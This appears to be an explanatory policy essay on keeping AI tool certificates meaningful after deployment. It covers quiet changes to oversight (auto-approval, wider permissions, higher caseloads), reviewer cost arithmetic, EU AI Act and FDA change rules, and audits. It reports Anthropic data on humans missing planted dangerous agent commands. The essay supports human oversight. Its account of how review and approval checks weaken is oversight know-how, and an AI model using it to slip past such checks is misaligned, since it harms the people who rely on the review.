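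Access to the underlying information is necessary in most jobs, but a link to it is weak evidence if, according to the logs, nobody opens it. The recruiter at the broadband company can read every detail about the 40 people the tool selected but nothing about the 360 it rejected, so the recruiter cannot see most of the tool's decisions. An explanation of the algorithm isn't always necessary, however. A doctor who examines a patient and forms a separate opinion can have a real role without knowing how the software produced its result.

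If an inspector could do only one of these checks at a support desk, planting errors would probably be the best choice, because it shows whether the agent can change a bad result, regardless of the job description. It would be of little use in hiring, where hiding the score from some recruiters and comparing their choices with those of the others would be more informative.

### What a marketing claim has to prove

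A provider that never seeks a certificate or a legal exemption may still advertise its tool as augmenting people. The US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the product, the harm if the claim is false, and what experts in the field would expect. If the advertisement refers to tests, the advertiser must have at least those tests. The British advertising code similarly requires advertisers to have documentary evidence for objective claims before publication.

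The FTC applied this rule to DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. An order finalized in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

"Our tool augments your team" is a much safer claim for an advertiser than "Agents resolve 30% more complaints." The first is so vague that a regulator may treat it as ordinary sales talk, while the second is an objective claim that would need evidence like the broadband company's trial. Advertising law is therefore stricter on providers who make precise claims. It also usually lets them keep their evidence private until a regulator asks for it, so a buyer can't tell a well-supported claim from a guess.

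EU regulators may use a precise advertisement as evidence of a system's intended purpose. A provider that promises employers 40% fewer bad hires would therefore have difficulty registering the same tool as a preparatory aid.

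## How a certified system can be changed afterwards

A company can also keep a system's name and certificate while changing how people work with it. Suppose the certificate for the broadband company's support tool applies only if agents approve every reply and have at least four minutes for each draft. The company could turn the tool into a replacement for those agents in several ways, most of which involve no programming.

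### From a setting to a new model

The table lists the changes roughly in order of effort.

| Change | Example at the support desk | Who makes it | Certified software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Drafts go out after 30 seconds unless an agent objects | A manager, with one setting | Untouched |
| New instructions | "Ask the agent if the account is unclear" becomes "always give a final answer" | Anyone who can edit the text | Untouched |
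| Wider permissions | The tool issues refunds itself instead of proposing them | An administrator | Untouched |
| Higher caseload | Each agent gets 400 drafts a day instead of 80 | A manager, in the rota | Untouched |
| Model update | A newer model writes the drafts | Usually the provider | Changed |
| Retraining | The company trains the model on old replies until it stops asking for confirmation | Technical staff, over weeks | Changed |

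A certificate can cover instructions and permissions, because an inspector can read them in the tool. It probably should cover them, since in the Turkish mathematics trial the same model harmed students' exam scores under one set of instructions and not under another. The caseload is harder to cover because it can change without any change to the tool. An agent with 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

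The company could let the tool issue refunds of up to £10, then £50, then £200, and every month add a few drafts to each agent's daily target. Each change might be sensible by itself and not look like replacing anyone, and the manager who made the last one might not know what the certificate required.

### What it costs to keep a reviewer

Suppose the tool alone gets 80% of complaints right, and the tool with an agent reviewing its drafts gets 84%. At 6 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 complaints takes 100 hours and prevents 40 errors, or one every 2.5 hours. If an agent costs £40 an hour, preventing each error costs £100, so the company saves money by removing the agents whenever an error costs it less than that.

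In general:

cost of preventing one error = w × t / (a_T − a_S)

Here w is the hourly cost of an agent, t is the review time in hours, and a_T and a_S are the accuracies of the team and of the system alone. A better model usually leaves fewer errors to catch, but the agent still has to read every draft. The table assumes that agents always remove a fifth of the tool's errors.

| Tool alone | Tool with agent | Errors prevented per 1,000 | Hours per error prevented | Cost per error prevented |
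|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 40 | 2.5 | £100 |
| 90% | 92% | 20 | 5 | £200 |
| 95% | 96% | 10 | 10 | £400 |
| 99% | 99.2% | 2 | 50 | £2,000 |

If an error costs the company £150, the company has good reason to keep its agents with the first model but remove them with the second. If agents make the tool's answers worse, as people did on average in the meta-analyses, removing them saves money and gives customers better answers.

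The company may not count costs that fall on other people. A customer who is wrongly refused £200 and gives up costs the company nothing. Suppose an error costs the company £60 on average. With 1,000 complaints a day, review costs £4,000 and prevents errors worth £2,400 to the company, so removing the agents would save £1,600 a day, or £400,000 over 250 working days. The company would have a financial reason to keep the agents only if losing the certificate cost more than that.

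Cutting review time can save money even when removing the agents doesn't. Suppose a one-minute review would prevent 20 of the 40 errors. That minute costs £33 per error prevented, and the other five minutes cost £167 per additional error prevented. A company that loses £120 on each error would keep its agents but give them one minute per draft. It would still have a human reviewer and an approval button, but it would no longer meet the certificate's conditions.

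But reviewing fewer drafts may sometimes use the agents' knowledge better. If the tool marks 200 of the 1,000 drafts as doubtful, and those contain 30 of the 40 preventable errors, checking only those drafts takes 20 hours, or 40 minutes per error. A certificate that requires approval of every reply would prohibit this arrangement.

### What coding agents show about approval

There is little evidence on how support desks change over time, but Anthropic has published figures on Claude Code, its programming product. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

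Users can switch off manual approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. The auto-approve rate measures how often people let Claude Code run without any manual approval. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, *Measuring agent autonomy*, the rate was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% among those with at least 750.

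*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may simply have been adjusting a default that didn't suit them. Another finding supports the idea that the trust was earned. Experienced users interrupted Claude more often than beginners, about 9% compared with 5%, so they may have stopped approving each step and instead watched and stepped in when necessary.

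But the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer interruptions from the start, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how much any one person changed.

Later figures suggest that users gave many approvals with little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

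People caught 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937, or 89%. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. That decline may be the most useful result for a certifier, because it suggests that a higher caseload can weaken review even if nobody cuts the time for each case.

The testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed, so adding a person to the check would have brought the total caught to 943 and raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that fewer interruptions were safe. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss.

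In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans. A certificate based on the old default would have been out of date within six months of the February study, even if no customer had changed a setting. It might also have kept the worse of two safety checks in place. However, users still made decisions when Claude proposed a plan instead of a single command, and they rejected 39% of those plans. A requirement for human approval might therefore do more good if it applied to plans.

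### When the law requires a new assessment

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. The support tool probably isn't high-risk, but the company's hiring tool is. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose.

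The company that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, as the European Commission's *Article 25* page explains. The same happens if it gives an ordinary system, such as a general-purpose chatbot, a new purpose that is high-risk. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system. It still has to share technical documents and known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

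*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as substantial. It is less clear whether a change would count if the retailer only adjusted the scoring weights and lowered the cut-off through the vendor's own settings, or if the vendor replaced the underlying model.

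Whether a change counts as a modification depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote its first assessment, because changes it planned for don't count. Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider could therefore keep advertising results from a setup its customers no longer use.

In the United States, the FDA lets providers of medical devices get approval for some changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the provider will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the provider can then make those changes without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI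 for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that other changes may still need a new application.

A similar plan for the support tool might allow the provider to replace the model if eighteen agents handle a fixed set of complaints at least as well with the new one. The provider could then update the tool without a new certification, and buyers would know in advance which updates were acceptable. But if the plan required testing only the model's own accuracy, an update could pass even if it made agents worse at their jobs.

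An approved update can also affect a system that nobody has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider of the first system improves the score under an approved plan. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested with and may miss patients who are getting worse.

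### Whether a staffing change counts

Suppose the broadband company gives each recruiter 200 applications a day to review instead of 40. This probably isn't a substantial modification by itself, because the EU definition refers to a change to the AI system, and the recruiter's workload is not obviously part of the system.

However, the intended purpose includes the "conditions of use" that the provider specifies, and Schnurr lists new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that could alter a system's risks. If the instructions require at least five minutes for each application, a company that allows one minute is breaking its duty to follow them, and a regulator might argue that it has also changed the intended purpose.

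If the instructions only call for review by a trained person, the company has much more freedom. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but they can organise their own resources as they see fit. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but no court has been able to rule on this because these duties don't apply yet. Providers have little reason to write a minimum review time into their instructions, since it would make their tools more expensive to use.

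The FDA's plans are even less likely to cover staffing, because they deal with changes to the device. If a hospital halves the time its radiologists have for each scan, the provider has not changed the device, so it has no reason to submit anything. To cover caseloads, a certifier would have to write a limit into the certificate and find a way to check it.

### Locks and records

A provider could lock the approval step so that the deployer can't switch it off. The lock's effect depends on who can remove it. Administrators of Claude Code can fix the default for their whole organisation, which stops employees from choosing another default and kept Anthropic's August change from affecting them. But the organisation can remove that lock at any time. If only the provider could remove the lock, the company would have to keep the approval button, although agents could still press it without reading.

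Locks also prevent improvements. The broadband company couldn't switch to checking only the doubtful drafts, and a lock on the model version would delay repairs to security flaws. Some buyers would choose a less restrictive product. A provider might reasonably lock a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as closing an account, and leave the rest to the deployer.

A signed configuration record makes changes visible but doesn't prevent them. Each night, a program could turn the model version, instructions, permissions and approval settings into a short code, then add the date and a digital signature. Changing a single letter of the instructions would produce a different code. An inspector could compare each night's code with the one from the certified setup without the company having to publish its instructions.

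Such records would be easy to keep and would catch most of the changes in the first table. They would also flag a corrected spelling mistake, so somebody would have to judge which differences matter. The company could still run a second, uncertified copy of the tool and show the inspector only the certified one. The record could also include the caseload, but the employer would supply that figure, and a signature can confirm who supplied a figure without confirming that it is accurate.

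Logs of human edits are better evidence of what agents do. The tool could record how long each draft was open and what the agent changed. If corrections fell from 12% of drafts to 3%, an inspector could plant errors to help tell whether the model had improved or the agents had stopped reading. Agents might object to having every minute recorded, particularly if managers use the same logs to set targets, and might make pointless edits to look busy.

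The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. A yearly inspection might therefore find half the year's logs gone. Many companies don't seem ready to keep even that much. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser reports repeatedly finding that deployers lack evidence they will need, and describes a common belief that these duties are the vendor's job.

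### Expiry dates, audits and reports from workers

An expiry date is the simplest remedy because the certificate lapses without anyone having to detect a change, but choosing the date is difficult. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, describes how this works for medical devices, which need recertification every five years. Assessments in Spain have typically taken 6 to 12 months, and recent ones have taken up to 18. At that speed, a tool that gets a new model every month would have changed many times before it received its certificate.

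Audits between those dates can catch changes sooner. Certifiers audit medical device makers yearly and also make unannounced visits, and they can suspend or withdraw a certificate after an audit. For a hiring tool, however, the EU lets the provider carry out even the first assessment itself, without an outside certifier.

Visits need to be unannounced because a company can restore its review times for a day it knows about. Suppose it cuts them only during its ten busiest weeks of the year. One visit in a random week has a 19% chance of finding the problem, and visits in four different random weeks have a chance of nearly 60%. Repeating the whole reader study is more expensive than a visit. The version with eighteen agents would take 720 hours, or £28,800 at £40 an hour, but the company spends about that much every seven days on reviewing 1,000 complaints a day.

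Each audit should compare the tool with the setup that originally passed, not with the one last audited. If agents catch 60% of planted errors at first, and that rate falls by 2 points after each of ten updates, it ends at 40% although no single update looks serious. Schnurr suggests a periodic check of this kind for the AI Act, to see whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that it would raise companies' compliance costs.

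Agents will usually know about a higher caseload before any inspector does. Under the AI Act, employers have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That duty doesn't cover a certificate's conditions, so a certifier would have to require employers to publish them. If a notice beside each desk stated that agents should have at least four minutes for each draft, any agent could tell whether the company was complying.

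Reports from workers are easy to collect, but agents may be afraid to report in case they lose their jobs, and recruits may assume that twenty seconds has always been normal. Some agents may welcome automatic approval because it makes their day easier, while others may exaggerate a problem to protect their jobs. A certifier should treat a report as a reason to inspect the logs or make a visit, and should let agents report without giving their names to the employer. For changes in caseload, combining reports with these checks is probably more useful than any lock.

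### Models that anyone can download

A provider can't enforce a lock on an open-weight model that a deployer runs on its own computers, because the deployer controls the software around the model and can remove the lock. The deployer can also retrain the model not to ask for confirmation. A licence may forbid this, but the provider would have no technical means of noticing a breach.

A provider that runs the model on its own servers has more control, because it can decide which version customers use and withdraw access from those who break the rules. But it doesn't see how many seconds an agent spends on a draft. Schnurr notes that providers with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor everything they do with the systems.

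One advantage of open-weight models for certification is that a company can keep its own copy and use the same version for years. An inspector can confirm from the file's hash that nobody has changed it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the company might have to take the provider's word that it hasn't changed.

Legal responsibility for a modified model is less settled. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that under EU guidelines, retraining a general-purpose model doesn't always make a company its provider. When it doesn't, neither the guidelines nor the AI Act makes clear who must ensure that the modified model complies. For a support tool built on such a model, a certifier could avoid the problem by issuing the certificate to the broadband company, which controls the model, the settings and the rota.
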